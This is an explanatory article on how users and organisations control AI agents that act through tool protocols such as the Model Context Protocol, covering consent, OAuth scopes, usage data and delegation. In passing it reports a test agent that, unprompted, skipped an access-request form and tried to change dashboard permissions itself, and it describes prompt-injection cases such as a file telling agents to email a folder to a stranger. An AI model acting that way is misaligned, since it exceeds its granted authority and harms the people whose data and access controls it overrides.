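# Control over the actions AI agents take on a user's behalf

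## AI agents, tools and the Model Context Protocol

An AI agent is an AI system that works on a task by choosing and calling tools, whereas a simple chatbot only produces text. People use agents to send messages, change files, run code and spend money. An agent is usually built around a large language model, a program that takes in text and produces more text. The model cannot delete a file or send an email by itself, so other software has to read its output, recognise a request for an action, and carry the action out. People's control over their agents depends largely on what happens between the model's request and the action.

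A tool is a function that an agent can call to read, analyse or change something outside the model, for example to search a mailbox or delete a file. The host is the application the user deals with, such as a chat program or a code editor. It runs the model and controls which tool calls go ahead. The server is the program that offers the tools, and it may run on the user's computer or on a company's machines elsewhere. The principal is the person or organisation for whom the agent acts, a term from the law and economics of people who act for others. A delegated action is one that an agent takes for its principal, using access that the principal gave it.

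### From one-off connectors to a shared protocol

Hosts and servers usually come from different makers. *Systematization of Knowledge* (2025), a survey of security in this field, divides the history of connecting them into three phases. At first, developers wrote custom code for each connection. Plugins, such as OpenAI's, came next. They had a standard form but tied developers to one company's models. The third phase is the open tool protocol, a shared standard that lets any compatible agent find and call any compatible tool. The most widely used one is the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which the AI company Anthropic published in November 2024.

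A common standard reduces the number of connectors developers have to write. Without one, making M applications work with N services takes up to M × N connectors, one for each pair. *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2025) points out that each of these connectors needs its own authentication, data conversion and error handling. With a common standard, each application and each service implements the protocol once, for a total of M + N implementations. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of 20 agent frameworks and 50 tools, which need 1,000 connectors without a protocol and 70 implementations with one.

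The protocol saves work only when many applications and many services use it. Connecting one application to 50 services would take 50 connectors without the protocol and 51 implementations with it, so a developer with a single product gains little until other people have written the servers. In *Introducing the Model Context Protocol*, Anthropic complained that every new data source required its own custom implementation. The company seems to have seen that developers would need existing servers, since it released ready-made ones for Google Drive, Slack, GitHub and other systems along with the specification.

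The protocol also changed who decides what an agent can do. When an application's maker wrote all its connectors, the maker chose which actions were available. Now a user can attach a server that the maker has never looked at. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026), a security analysis, notes that MCP has no mandatory review of servers and that people typically install them straight from source-code repositories. A server on the user's own machine may run with the same system access as the user.

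In December 2025, Anthropic donated the protocol to the Agentic AI Foundation, a fund under the non-profit Linux Foundation. Anthropic, OpenAI and the payments company Block had founded the fund. According to the project's post on the transfer (Model Context Protocol, 2025), the foundation's board decides on budgets and new projects, while the protocol's existing maintainers still decide what goes into it. ChatGPT, Gemini and Microsoft Copilot already supported the protocol at the time of the transfer.

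The current version of the Model Context Protocol is named after its release date, 2026-07-28. Its main change is the removal of sessions. Under the previous version, a host first had to identify itself to a server and then attach a session number to every later message. Now each request is self-contained and includes the protocol version and the host's identity. A smaller change, which matters more to users, is that a server may send the user a question only while it is handling a request. The protocol's maintainers previously recommended this and now require it. When they announced the release candidate in May 2026, they explained that every such question now traces back to something the user or the agent started.

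The Model Context Protocol (2026) release post of 28 July reports close to half a billion downloads a month for the main development kits, the libraries programmers use to build hosts and servers. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026), published the same day, gives a more cautious "400M". The figure in December 2025 was 97 million, but that covered two programming languages, according to Anthropic's *Donating the Model Context Protocol and establishing the Agentic AI Foundation*, while the July figure covers four. Downloads are a loose measure of use because automated systems fetch the same library repeatedly. The release post also includes a figure closer to actual use, from Austin Parker of Honeycomb, a company that sells software for monitoring other software. He reports that agents now make nearly 20% of the interactive queries on its service each month.

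### One request, step by step

Suppose that a user has connected a file server to a chat application and types "clean up my old files".

The host sends the server a tools/list request to get a list of its tools. For each tool, the list gives a name, a description in ordinary language and a schema that formally specifies the tool's inputs. Suppose the server has three tools, which list, archive and delete files. Several people could already prevent a deletion at this stage. The user could have chosen not to connect the server. The server's operator can leave the deletion tool off the list, and the Model Context Protocol specification's rules on tools allow the list to vary with the caller's permissions. The host's maker can also withhold a tool from the model.

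Next, as *Scalable LLM Agent Tool Access in the Cloud* (2026) describes the process, the host combines the user's words with the tool descriptions into a single prompt and runs the model on it. The model picks a tool and fills in the arguments. For this task it would probably call the listing tool first, take in the dates that come back, and only then request a deletion. The user has not defined "old". The model may settle on a cut-off, or it may reply with a question, and in that case the action stops until the user has answered. If the model goes ahead, its output is a short piece of structured text. In MCP's format, with an invented tool name and without the fields for version and identity, the call looks like this:

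```
{"method": "tools/call",
 "params": {"name": "delete_files",
            "arguments": {"paths": ["a", "b", "c"]}}}
```

The host receives the call before anything happens to the files. It can forward the call, refuse it, or show the user an approval prompt, which is a request to allow or refuse that one action. A company may also check calls at a gateway, a program through which it routes its traffic. Since the July revision, every call to a remote server must include the tool's name in its header, the outer part of the message, so a gateway can block all calls to delete_files without opening the messages.

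The call then reaches the server, which has to check the inputs and the caller's access rights, and which can refuse. It can also suspend the call and return a question for the user. The release-candidate announcement has an example that happens to fit this case. Here it is in shortened form, with the spelling of the final version:

```
{"resultType": "input_required",
 "inputRequests": {"confirm": {
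   "message": "Delete 3 files?",
   "schema": {"type": "boolean"}}}}
```

The host displays the question and, under the Model Context Protocol, must make clear which server sent it and let the user decline or cancel. If the user accepts, the host resends the original call with the answer attached, and the server deletes the files. Inian Parameshwaran, head of product at the database company Supabase, wrote in the release post that the company plans to use this feature to have users confirm the cost of a new project, or a query that would delete data, before its tools act.

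In this example, the user sees the number of files but not their names. The full message includes the names, but in an encoded field that the host sends back to the server with the answer. Decoded, the field contains a step number and the list "a", "b", "c". A user who clicks "yes" agrees to lose three files without learning which ones. The example only illustrates a message format, and the server's developer can write a better question, but the protocol doesn't require this.

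Finally, the server returns the result and the host passes it to the model, which writes an answer or calls another tool. By this point nobody can stop the deletion, but the user can try to undo it if the server kept copies, or can stop the next call. The model may well make another call even after a failure, because the maintainers recommend that hosts pass a tool's error messages to the model so that it can correct itself and retry. This helps when the model got a date format wrong. It also means that blocking one call does not end the task, since an agent that cannot delete the files may try to move them.

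The server and the host have different information. The Model Context Protocol is designed to keep the full conversation history with the host, so that servers cannot read all of it. The file server in the example receives three file paths but not the words "old files", so it cannot check whether the user wanted those files deleted. The host has the user's words but may lack the information that one of the files is the only copy. An approval prompt from the host and a confirmation question from the server can both be useful for the same deletion, because the host can compare the call with the request and the server can describe the consequences.

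### Consent, and who has to obtain it

The overview of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) specification lists "User Consent and Control" first among its key principles. Users must understand and explicitly consent to all data access and operations, and they must retain control over what actions are taken. Hosts must obtain explicit consent before invoking any tool. The specification acknowledges that MCP "cannot enforce these security principles at the protocol level" and leaves application developers to provide the consent screens and access controls.

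The Model Context Protocol specifies the format of messages between host and server. It probably cannot ensure that a person sees an approval prompt before the host sends a message, because that step happens inside the host and the message looks the same either way.

The wording is also weaker than it first appears. In the specification, "must" and "should" have their formal meaning only in capitals, and the "must" in the sentence about consent is in lower case. The page on tools uses capitals, but with the weaker word: there SHOULD always be a human in the loop who can deny a tool call. Under the convention that the maintainers follow, a developer may depart from this recommendation for good reason. The sentence has not changed since the first version of the Model Context Protocol (2024) specification. The maintainers also recommend confirmation for "sensitive operations", but don't list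 which operations are sensitive. So a host that deletes files without a prompt can still conform to MCP. A stricter rule would have a drawback, since an agent may read fifty files before it deletes one, and few people want to answer a prompt for each.

A server that asks the user a question has a similar problem, because it receives the answer "accept" but cannot check that a person gave it. Some hosts do not support such questions, and the server must not send them any. The person who consents is also not always the person who typed the request. Anthropic says that in business accounts of its assistant, Claude, an administrator can authorise a connection once for everyone, and employees inherit the access when they first log in. This makes it less clear who the principal is, since the employee wrote the request but the employer may own the files.

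According to the Model Context Protocol roadmap, last updated in November 2026, the protocol's authorisation rules assume "a person with a browser at consent time", but the caller is increasingly an agent that acts for an absent user or starts further agents. Ways for a server to tell whether a human is present are still under discussion, and the next version of the specification is due in March 2027.

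### What "control" can mean

Whether a user controls an agent is really several questions, and an agent can do well on one and badly on another. A user may have approved every single call and still lose the wrong files, because the prompts gave only a number. An agent may do exactly what its instructions require and still have far more access than the task needs. With the file example, the questions are these:

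- Permission: which files could the agent delete at all, and who gave it that access?
- Reliability: if the request is clear and nobody interferes, does the agent delete the right files and then stop?
- Resistance to manipulation: one of the old files contains a sentence that tells any agent reading it to email the folder to a stranger. Does the agent do it?
- Supervision: can somebody see what the agent is doing in time to stop it, or undo the deletion afterwards?
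- Loyalty: the maker of the host also sells storage space. Does the agent suggest the clean-up that suits the user, or the larger storage plan?
- Final say: who decides what the instructions and the contract leave open, such as the meaning of "old"?
- Responsibility: a deleted file turns out to have been the only copy of a signed contract. Who answers for the loss: the user, the maker of the host, the company behind the model or the operator of the server?

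## What agents can do through tool protocols

### Action space, autonomy and capability

An agent's action space is the set of actions its tools allow it to take. In the file server example, the agent can list, archive and delete files. If the user also connects a mail server, the agent can email those files too.

Autonomy is how far an agent proceeds without a person prompting it. Stein (2026), in *How are AI agents used?*, points out that this depends on how people configure the system, not on its tools. An agent that can only delete files but never has to ask first has a small action space and a lot of autonomy. Host applications often let people control one but not the other. *An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications* (2026) reports that 77.2% of the applications it examined let people switch servers or tools on and off, which changes the action space. Only 37.2% require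 approval before a tool call runs, which limits autonomy.

Capability is how hard a task the agent can complete. *TheMCPCompany* (Esfandiarpoor, Bach and colleagues, 2025) simulated a software company in which agents had 18,505 tools, almost 17,000 of them for Azure, Microsoft's cloud computing platform. On the hardest Azure tasks, such as repairing a broken application, even the best models tested failed almost completely. The agents misdiagnosed the fault or carried out only part of the repair. Those models date from 2025 and the failure rate is probably out of date, but an agent can still have a tool without being able to use it well. An agent can also become more powerful without new access if the host's maker replaces its model with a better one.

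### Reading, reasoning and acting

Stein sorts tools by their direct effect, following a scheme from CAISI, the US government's centre for AI standards. Perception tools read data, reasoning tools analyse it or plan with it, and action tools change something outside the agent, for example by editing a file, sending an email or steering a drone. An agent without action tools can still mislead its user, but its bad advice changes something outside the agent only if a person acts on it.

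A second division concerns how much of the world a tool opens up. A narrow-purpose tool works in one constrained environment, such as a single company's ticket service. A general-purpose tool gives access to an open-ended one, such as the web or a whole computer. Stein gives an example of each combination:

| | Perception | Reasoning | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow-purpose | Search for tickets on Ticketmaster | Work through biomedical research questions | Send cryptocurrency through Coinbase |
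| General-purpose | Search the internet with DuckDuckGo | Check any website for accessibility | Operate a computer by mouse clicks |

The list of tools is a fair description of what an agent can do if the tools are narrow, but not if they are general-purpose. If the operator of the file server leaves delete_files off the list but the agent also has a command line, the agent can still delete the files with one command. ChatGPT can reach a user's Google Drive through a dedicated Drive tool, through a browser if it has the user's login, or through code if it has an access token, so removing the Drive tool closes only one of these routes.

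The main limit on a general-purpose tool is the account it runs under. A local server may have the user's system access, so a command-line tool on an employee's laptop can do more or less whatever the employee can do there.

### What developers publish and install

Stein, of the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, has made the largest attempt so far to measure the range of actions that agents in general can take. The study covers 177,436 public MCP tools created between November 2024 and February 2026.

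To find servers, Stein searched the code-hosting site GitHub for projects that had at least one star from another user and contained the words "mcp server" in their name, description, tags or readme file. Stein added more from a registry called Smithery and two popular lists, for a total of 73,338 candidates. After removing duplicates and unstarred projects, Stein had a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, discard the entries that were not servers, which left 19,388. To estimate use, Stein collected monthly download counts from npm and PyPI, the public registries from which programmers install JavaScript and Python packages. These counts were available for 3,854 servers, which provide about a quarter of the tools.

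The same model then classified the tools. To assign a field of work, it matched each tool to a task in O\*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations. People with master's degrees or doctorates in machine learning labelled samples without seeing the model's answers. They agreed with the model in 81% of cases on whether a tool was for perception, reasoning or action, 78% on its field of work, and 72% on whether its purpose was narrow or general. The last question has only two possible answers, so they would often agree with the model by chance. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the score for that question is 0.3.

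Software development and other IT work account for 67% of the tools and 90% of server downloads. Business management, finance and customer service come second, with 18% of the tools but 5% of the downloads.

Action tools rose from 27% to 65% of downloads over the sixteen months. They are only 36% of published tools, while perception tools are about half, so the rise largely reflects a change in which servers people install. The increase came mainly from tools for particular programs at first, and later from tools that operate a browser or a whole computer. General-purpose tools grew from 41% to 50% of downloads, and 94% of general-purpose server downloads were of servers that could take actions. Playwright, Microsoft's server for controlling a web browser, is a prominent example.

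Browsers are popular even though narrow tools can work better. On office tasks in TheMCPCompany, agents with a hand-picked set of narrow tools scored almost 14 points higher than agents with a text-based browser, at less than half the cost. When the agents had to find the right tools themselves, the advantage fell to about 5 points. People probably install browsers partly because a browser works on every website, whereas somebody has to write each narrow tool.

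Download counts exist only for whole servers, so Stein's figure of 65% relies on the strong assumption that each installation means one use of every tool on the server. Each installation of the example file server would add one use of a perception tool and two uses of action tools, even if the agent only listed files. Thirteen servers also account for 79% of npm downloads, so misclassifying a few of them could shift the totals. Among servers published by registered companies, the share of action tools rose even more, from 21% to 71%. This gives the finding some support, but these servers account for 45 million of the 78 million downloads, so it is hardly an independent check. The share of action tools probably did rise, but the exact size of the increase is much less certain.

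### Stakes, payments and tools written by agents

Stein estimated the stakes using an O\*NET survey that asks employees how far their decisions affect other people, or their employer's reputation and money. Each occupation gets a score from 0 to 100 based on the answers, and each tool gets the score of the occupation it supports. Scores above 75 count as high stakes and scores from 50 to 75 as medium. Most action tools, such as those for systems administrators, are medium stakes. Finance is the main exception, with more action tools than expected for a field with such high stakes.

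This measure rates the importance of a job rather than of an action. Stein found that tools for high-stakes occupations usually support the less critical parts of the work. Medical tools, for example, process images but do not authorise prescriptions. The measure can also understate the stakes, since a tool that deletes databases would get the medium score of a systems administrator whether it deletes a test copy or a hospital's records.

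The number of servers able to make payments grew from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026, a factor of about 34. Many more agents could therefore be given a way to spend money. This growth isn't evidence that developers were turning to payments in particular, because the number of public tools of all kinds grew by a factor of 36 in the same period. Stein distinguishes servers that only display payment information, those that create a payment link, those that pay through a company such as PayPal, and those that transfer money directly. Direct transfers in cryptocurrency worry financial regulators most, because they are harder to reverse and less closely supervised.

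Agents also help to write the tools. Among newly published servers, the share with signs of AI assistance in the first month rose from 6% in January 2025 to 62% in February 2026. A single sign was enough to count a server, such as a coding agent named as co-author or a settings file for one, so the assistance could range from a small correction to the whole program. The count also missed help that left no trace. A commercial AI-text detector flagged the readme files of 85 projects in a sample of 197, but Stein's method had picked out only 24 of those 85.

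Making tools easier to write makes it easier to extend an agent's action space. It may also make that space harder to measure, since an agent that writes a tool for a single task has no reason to publish it. Stein expects monitoring published tools to stop being useful if agents start building tools as they need them.

### What downloads cannot show

A download shows that a computer fetched a server, but not whether an agent called any of its tools, which ones, or for what purpose. Repeated automatic downloads inflate the figures, while people who connect to a server through a chat application may use it constantly without being counted, because the company behind it runs it remotely. Downloads therefore overrepresent developers and experimental use. When Stein compared downloads with Smithery's own usage counts, the share of IT tools was about 80% by usage instead of 90% by downloads, and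 the paper's appendix gives a still lower share.

*Agents for Everyone* (2026) describes a workshop for curators, the specialists who maintain scientific databases, and analyses 5,816 tool calls from 153 session logs. The command line accounted for 47% of the calls, mostly for querying research databases and running scripts. An MCP server for looking up scientific terms accounted for 13%, and most of the rest were calls to read or edit files. Most of this activity would not appear in download statistics for MCP servers. The sample is small and comes from one product, and the label "command line" doesn't distinguish between reading a file and deleting it.

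*MCP-Eco* (2026) links servers to the software projects whose settings list them. These links show which servers developers chose for a project. That is better evidence of use than a download, but it doesn't record what the agents did.

### A million tool calls

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analyses a random sample of 998,481 actual tool calls from the company's public API, the service other companies use to build Claude models into their own products. Software engineering accounted for nearly half of the calls. Business intelligence, customer service, sales, finance and e-commerce followed, each with no more than a few per cent. Stein's figure of 90% for software is compatible with Anthropic's lower figure because Stein counts installations, mostly by programmers, while Anthropic counts calls from customers' products.

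Claude rated the risk of each call from 1, where a mistake would have no consequences, to 10, where it could cause substantial harm. It rated autonomy the same way. The authors then grouped similar calls and averaged the scores. Most actions were low-risk. The riskiest group they list, building hidden backdoors to steal access keys, averaged 6.0, but they suspect that many of these calls were security tests. Moving containers of reactive chemicals in a laboratory averaged 4.8, and retrieving patients' medical records averaged 4.4.

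Trading cryptocurrency for profit scored 7.7 for autonomy but only 2.2 for risk, even though trading is high-stakes by Stein's measure. Claude's risk rating may be low because the trades were small or simulated, and Anthropic says it cannot tell whether anybody executed them. The score is also an average, so the group could include a trade that empties an account.

Only 0.8% of the actions appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer, and a person seemed to be involved in most calls in some way. But at that rate, an agent that makes 38 calls in a session, the average in the curators' workshop, would take about three irreversible actions in every ten sessions. ITmedia's *MCPは「AIとツールをつなぐ」で止まらない 共同開発者が語ったこれまでとこれから*, a Japanese report on a talk by one of the protocol's creators, puts Claude's calls through MCP-compatible connections at over 1.2 billion a month in early 2026.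 The same share of those calls would be over 9.6 million irreversible actions a month, though it may well not apply, since the calls come from a different set of users and products.

The 0.8% is uncertain because irreversible actions are rare, so small errors in the ratings make a large difference. If Claude wrongly marked one reversible call in 200 as irreversible and made no other mistakes, the true share would be about 0.3%. If it instead missed half of the irreversible calls, the true share would be 1.6%. These error rates are invented. Anthropic's staff could not find the real ones because, for privacy reasons, they could not read the underlying calls. They did check the method against internal data where they could.

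Other reasons for caution are that the sample covers only one company's models and that Claude rated Claude's behaviour. It judged each call without seeing the whole session or what happened afterwards. Whether a deletion is reversible depends on whether the server kept a copy, which the call usually doesn't show. Each call also counts separately, so a coding task with hundreds of edits outweighs a booking that takes three calls, and routine edits may lower the irreversible share.

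### Use in the second half of 2026

Use has grown quickly since these two studies. According to the Agentic AI Foundation's *MCP Usage Surged as the Protocol Went Stateless* (2026), ChatGPT users made 98 times as many MCP tool calls in August as in January, and calls more than doubled during August alone. The foundation has an interest in the protocol's success. It also gives no absolute number, and a 98-fold increase is easier to reach from a low start. OpenAI was also bringing full MCP support to ChatGPT at the time, including tools that take actions. At Railway, a software hosting company, daily MCP users grew by more than 500% from July to August. Deploying software and reading logs were among their most common requests, so at least some of this growth involved action tools.

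In November, Anthropic claimed over 700 million monthly downloads of the protocol's development kits and more than 10,000 connectors for Claude. Diario TI's *Los servidores MCP ya pueden entregar a Claude instrucciones de uso propias* says nobody has independently verified these figures. In early December, *MCP servers ranked by measured installs*, from the tracking site AgentMarketIndex, listed 78,140 servers but had installation figures for fewer than a third. Ten servers accounted for about 65% of the 99 million installations it measured over 30 days, so use is still concentrated on a few servers. None of these sources separates tools that read data from tools that take actions, so they can't show whether the share of action tools has risen further since February.

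### What tools permit in combination

All of these studies classify tools or calls one at a time, but an agent can use what one tool returns as the input for another. Suppose a user has connected servers for mail, calendar and payments, and writes, "Sign me up for the pottery course Ana mentioned, if I can make it."

The agent searches the mail and finds Ana's message with the school's flyer, which lists six Tuesday evenings, a non-refundable €240 fee and an account number. It checks the calendar and finds those evenings free. It then transfers the money, adds the dates to the calendar and emails the school to confirm.

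The agent could have found the course and written to the school with the mail server alone, but it could not have paid. The calendar server alone would have shown that the Tuesdays were free. The payment server could have sent the money, but it requires an amount and a recipient, and the user gave neither. Together, the three servers let the agent find an offer, decide that it suits the user, accept it, and pay for it.

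Mistakes pass from one tool to the next in the same way. The flyer may be last year's, or the user may keep family appointments in a different calendar. The payment server would still receive a plausible amount and a valid account number, so it could not detect the mistake. An attacker could exploit the same chain of tools by planting instructions in an email.

Users usually connect servers one at a time, and each may seem reasonable by itself. But three servers can be used in seven combinations, counting each one alone, and ten servers in 2^10 − 1 = 1,023. Most of these are useless and many are harmless. In the foundation's example, a user asks ChatGPT for help preparing for a meeting, and it may read the calendar, Slack messages, emails and documents in Google Drive. Adding a payment tool would let the agent spend money based on anything it reads. Without that tool, the agent in the pottery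 example could still find the course, check the dates and draft the reply, and the user would make the payment.

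## Permission: what a user authorises

An employee named Emily has a customer review tomorrow. She asks her company's AI assistant, "Can you get me view access to the Acme usage dashboard?" Vivek Vuppala, who has built AI products for businesses, follows this invented request from start to finish in Biometric Update's *A verified user doesn’t give an AI agent unlimited authority*. It involves four things that people often run together:

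- Who the user is: Emily's sign-in establishes this.
- What she wants: she wants to see the dashboard before the review.
- What the agent may do: under the company's rules, it may file a request for access but may not grant access.
- What she agreed to: the agent shows her the exact request it will submit, and she confirms that one request.

An agent can identify the right user and understand her perfectly, and still do something it isn't permitted to do. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) lists authentication and authorisation as separate items. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) distinguishes a grant from an approval. A user makes a grant when she delegates part of her authority to an agent under stated conditions, and gives an approval when she confirms one sensitive operation or extends the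 grant.

### From sign-in to token

MCP handles permission with OAuth, a standard that lets a user give a program access to an account without giving it the password. In the file server example, the procedure from the Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) runs roughly as follows:

1. The host sends the server a request without a token. The server refuses it and replies with the scope it requires, such as files:read. A scope is the stated limit of a permission.
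2. The host looks up the authorisation server, which is the program that signs users in and issues tokens. The file server's operator or a separate organisation may run it.
3. The host opens a browser page, and the user signs in.
4. A consent screen shows which program wants access and with which scopes. The user accepts or refuses.
5. The authorisation server sends a code back through the browser. The host exchanges the code for an access token, a string of characters that works like a ticket.
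6. The host attaches the token to every request. The file server checks that the token is valid, that it is meant for this server, and that its scopes cover the request.
7. The token expires. If the host also received a refresh token, it can get a new access token without asking the user again.

The user signs in at step 3 and agrees to the scopes at step 4. Nobody records what she wants the agent to do at any step, and she may finish the procedure before she has thought of a task.

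The Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) recommends short-lived access tokens to reduce the damage from a leak. An agent whose host has a refresh token can keep working after its first access token expires, so expiry restricts someone who steals an access token more than it restricts the agent.

All of this is optional in MCP. A server on the user's own machine normally takes its credentials from local settings, and the user may never see a consent screen. *AIP* (Prakash, 2026) cites a 2025 Knostic scan of about 2,000 MCP servers, none of which had authentication. That finding may well be out of date.

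### How MCP's rules have changed

The March 2025 revision of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) added an OAuth framework. Since June 2025, hosts have had to name the server they want a token for, to stop malicious servers from obtaining access tokens (Model Context Protocol, 2025, June change list). The November revision added incremental consent (Model Context Protocol, 2025, November change list), which lets a host start with a few scopes and ask for more when the agent needs them.

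The Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) describes the July 2026 revision. If an authorisation server identifies itself in its reply, the host must now check that it is the expected server. The host also must not reuse its credentials with a different authorisation server. Tabata (2026), in *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28*, finds no fundamentally new concepts in these changes, only established OAuth practice applied to agents. Most of them make it harder for a token to reach the wrong party, but they don't let the user specify what the token is for.

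Incremental consent can expand what an agent may do, but it doesn't reduce it. Suppose the agent has files:read and tries to delete a file. The server refuses and says that deletion requires files:write. The host then requests the new scope along with all the scopes it requested before. The maintainers chose this rule so that an agent doesn't lose permissions it needs for other operations, but no step in the procedure removes files:write once the agent has finished deleting files.

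The first request can also be broad. If a server doesn't specify which scopes it needs, the host asks for every scope on the server's published list. In the November 2025 text, the Model Context Protocol maintainers defended this rule by saying that it "minimizes user friction" and that hosts usually know too little about a service to choose scopes. They removed this defence from the July 2026 text but kept the rule, expecting servers to publish only a minimal list.

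### What a scope leaves out

Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise her lease, and the host has a token with the scope files:read. The agent can read the lease, but it can also read her medical letters, read every file repeatedly, and do so again next week if the host can renew the token. The scope specifies a kind of operation, but not its purpose, who may receive the data, how many times the agent may use the access or when the task ends.

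The server's developer could close part of this gap by defining a separate scope for the lease alone. Scopes are just names, and under the current rules a server may work out the required scope from the details of a request. Restricting who can receive the lease is harder. If the user has also connected a mail server, the agent has a second token for sending mail. The file server checks the first token and the mail server checks the second, and both checks succeed even if the agent sends the lease to a stranger. As Zhou and Zhang point out, access to a document need not include authority to transmit it, but neither server has the information to enforce that difference.

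A similar problem arises when time passes after the user grants permission. WorkOS, a company that sells sign-in software, gives the example of an agent that calls a tool named delete_production_database. The user granted the scope admin:write three hours earlier, when connecting the server, and the token is still valid. The call goes ahead because MCP has a standard way for the server to ask for a broader scope, but no standard way for it to ask for proof that the user is still there.

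In *Overlaying Governance*, Ibrahim and Li (2026) see a more general mismatch between scopes, which list operations in advance, and agents, which can come up with actions that nobody listed.

### The confused deputy

A confused deputy is a trusted program that is led to use its own privileges for someone not entitled to them. Suppose Emily's company lets the assistant work through a shared administrator account, which is a quick way to get a demonstration running. Emily writes, "The owner is out today. Can you just give me access?" She has no right to change the dashboard's permissions, but the assistant's account does, and her request may be enough to make the assistant change them. If it does, the log will show only that an administrator account made the change, so anyone who later asks why Emily can see Acme's data will find no record of who requested or approved it.

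Vuppala says in Biometric Update that a tester mentioned to his test agent that a dashboard's owner was out and that the deadline was the next day. Within seconds, the agent skipped the request form and tried to change the permissions directly. Nobody had told it to, and no attacker was involved. This single anecdote doesn't show how often agents behave this way. A hidden instruction in a document could lead an agent to do the same.

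His solution is to withhold the privilege from the agent, whose connection can check who has access but cannot change it. A separate program can make the change, but only after the designated approver has signed off. That program reads the details from the approved record, not from the agent, and checks that Emily still works on the Acme account. If the agent tries to grant access itself, the application blocks the attempt, whatever the reason.

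The Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* uses "confused deputy" for a narrower attack. Some MCP servers are go-betweens for another company's service and use a single fixed identity there. When a user first consents, that company's site may store a cookie so it doesn't have to ask again. An attacker then registers their own program with the go-between and sends the user a link. When the user clicks it, the site finds the cookie and skips the consent screen, and the go-between sends the access code to the attacker. To prevent this, the go-between must get separate consent for each program. It also must not accept tokens meant for other servers or pass a host's token to the other company.

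These rules would not help Emily's company. Its assistant is the right program and has a valid token for the right application, but the person it is acting for isn't entitled to the result.

### Permission for one transaction

One remedy is to authorise a single action instead of a type of action. In Emily's case, the workflow records the agent, her account, the dashboard and the one permitted action, submitting one request for viewing access. The request system accepts a matching submission only once. If the connection fails and the agent sends the same request again, the system returns the original tracking number instead of creating a second request. The authorisation expires if the agent doesn't use it. The Rich Authorization Requests standard already lets a program ask for permission to take one action on one resource.

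The record is only as reliable as the evidence that a person confirmed it, because an agent that can click its own approve button can authorise itself. For riskier requests, Biometric Update suggests requiring confirmation that the agent cannot produce, such as a tap on a passkey device or a biometric check. The company still has to decide what Emily may delegate.

This approach works best when somebody can name the action in advance, as with a dashboard request or a bank transfer. It works poorly for research, because the agent has to read some files to find out which others it needs.

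### Tokens that name the agent

If an agent uses the token of its user, Emily, the application cannot distinguish the agent's calls from hers. The OAuth Token Exchange standard lets the agent act for Emily under its own identity. The application could then let Emily delete a dashboard but refuse the same call from the agent. Ibrahim and Li also want agents to have their own identities and never impersonate users.

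Sources disagree about how much such a token records. According to Biometric Update, it records both identities. Prakash objects that the exchange produces a new token with no record of the original chain of authorisation. They may be describing different cases, since Vuppala discusses one user with one agent and Prakash is concerned with several agents in a row.

A name is also useful only if somebody has checked it. Hosts usually supply their own description when they register with an authorisation server. The Model Context Protocol's *OIDC Refresh Token Guidance* warns that a malicious program could make false claims in this description to obtain long-lived tokens, and suggests extra checks such as lists of approved domains. Even a verified name identifies only the program, and its maker may have changed the model or the instructions since the user agreed.

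### Rules based on relationships

The contents of a token stay the same until it expires, even if Emily moves to another customer's account an hour later. Relationship-based access control avoids this by looking up the current facts at each request. The system stores relationships such as "Emily is assigned to Acme" and "people assigned to Acme may view this dashboard". To decide whether user u has relation r to object o, it checks whether u belongs to the set of users who currently have that relation:

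Check(u, r, o) is true if and only if u ∈ Users(o, r)

Ibrahim and Li add agents to this scheme. An agent's request must pass the organisation's existing rules, and the user's delegation to the agent must also be in force and cover the object. Delegations can have conditions. An employee might let an agent read her mailbox only from inside the company network, or let it edit proposals but not budgets. If somebody removes Emily from the Acme account, the agent's next request fails.

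The paper proves that the added rules behave as intended and measures their speed on large artificial data sets. These results don't show whether companies would keep thousands of relationships up to date. The check happens when the agent asks for the data, so it doesn't control what the agent does with the figures after reading them.

### Signed mandates

A payment mandate is a signed statement of what an agent may spend. It can include the payee, a maximum amount and an expiry date. Whoever executes the payment checks the transaction against these limits. Prakash mentions Mastercard's Verifiable Intent as a proposal for purchases by agents and includes a budget ceiling in his own design.

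*Delegation Receipt Protocol for AI Agent Authorization* (Nelson, 2026) applies the same idea to actions in general. Nelson focuses on the operator, the company that builds and runs the agent. The user tells the operator what she wants, and the operator writes the agent's instructions, but she has no proof of what she agreed to. Nelson proposes that she sign a receipt before the agent starts. The receipt lists the allowed and forbidden actions, a time window and a digital fingerprint of the operator's instructions, and it goes into a public log that nobody can alter undetected. If the operator later changes the instructions, they no longer match the fingerprint. The proposal is an individual draft from a vendor, not a standard, and is due to expire on 15 December 2026.

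A signature proves that the user agreed to the terms, but the terms may still be wrong for her. In the pottery example, the user could sign a mandate for €240 to the school's account. If the agent took the details from last year's flyer, the payment would match the mandate and still be a mistake. Nelson also bans ordinary language from the scope fields so that a program can check them, so a purpose such as "for my tax return" cannot be one of the limits.

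### Agents that delegate to agents

An agent may hand part of a task to another agent, which may then delegate to a third. Under OAuth, only the authorisation server can narrow a token's scopes, so the first agent can't restrict its own token before passing it on. Prakash proposes a token made of signed blocks. The person or system that starts the task signs the first block, which contains the scopes, a budget, an expiry time and the maximum number of delegations. Each agent that delegates adds a signed block that names the next agent and can narrow the permissions but not widen them. A server can verify the whole chain.

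In Prakash's tests, the system rejected all 600 attempted attacks and added 2.35 milliseconds to a task with several agents, less than 0.1% of the total time. The short delay is believable because checking signatures is fast. The attack results are weaker evidence, since Prakash is testing his own proposal.

Giving each agent in a chain of delegation no more authority than the one above it does not limit their combined authority. Suppose an agent with a budget of €300 delegates to ten others and gives each a limit of €300. Together they could spend €3,000 unless some service keeps a running total. In their review of 89 sources, Surapani and colleagues name limiting such accumulation as one of the main unsolved problems. Stopping the chain is also difficult because, as Zhou and Zhang note, a delegated agent can keep working after the agent above it has changed its plan.

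### Tool annotations: hints and enforced rules

A host needs some way to decide which calls require an approval prompt. Since March 2025, MCP servers have been able to attach four hints to each tool. The Model Context Protocol maintainers' post on these annotations gives the defaults and examples of what a host might do:

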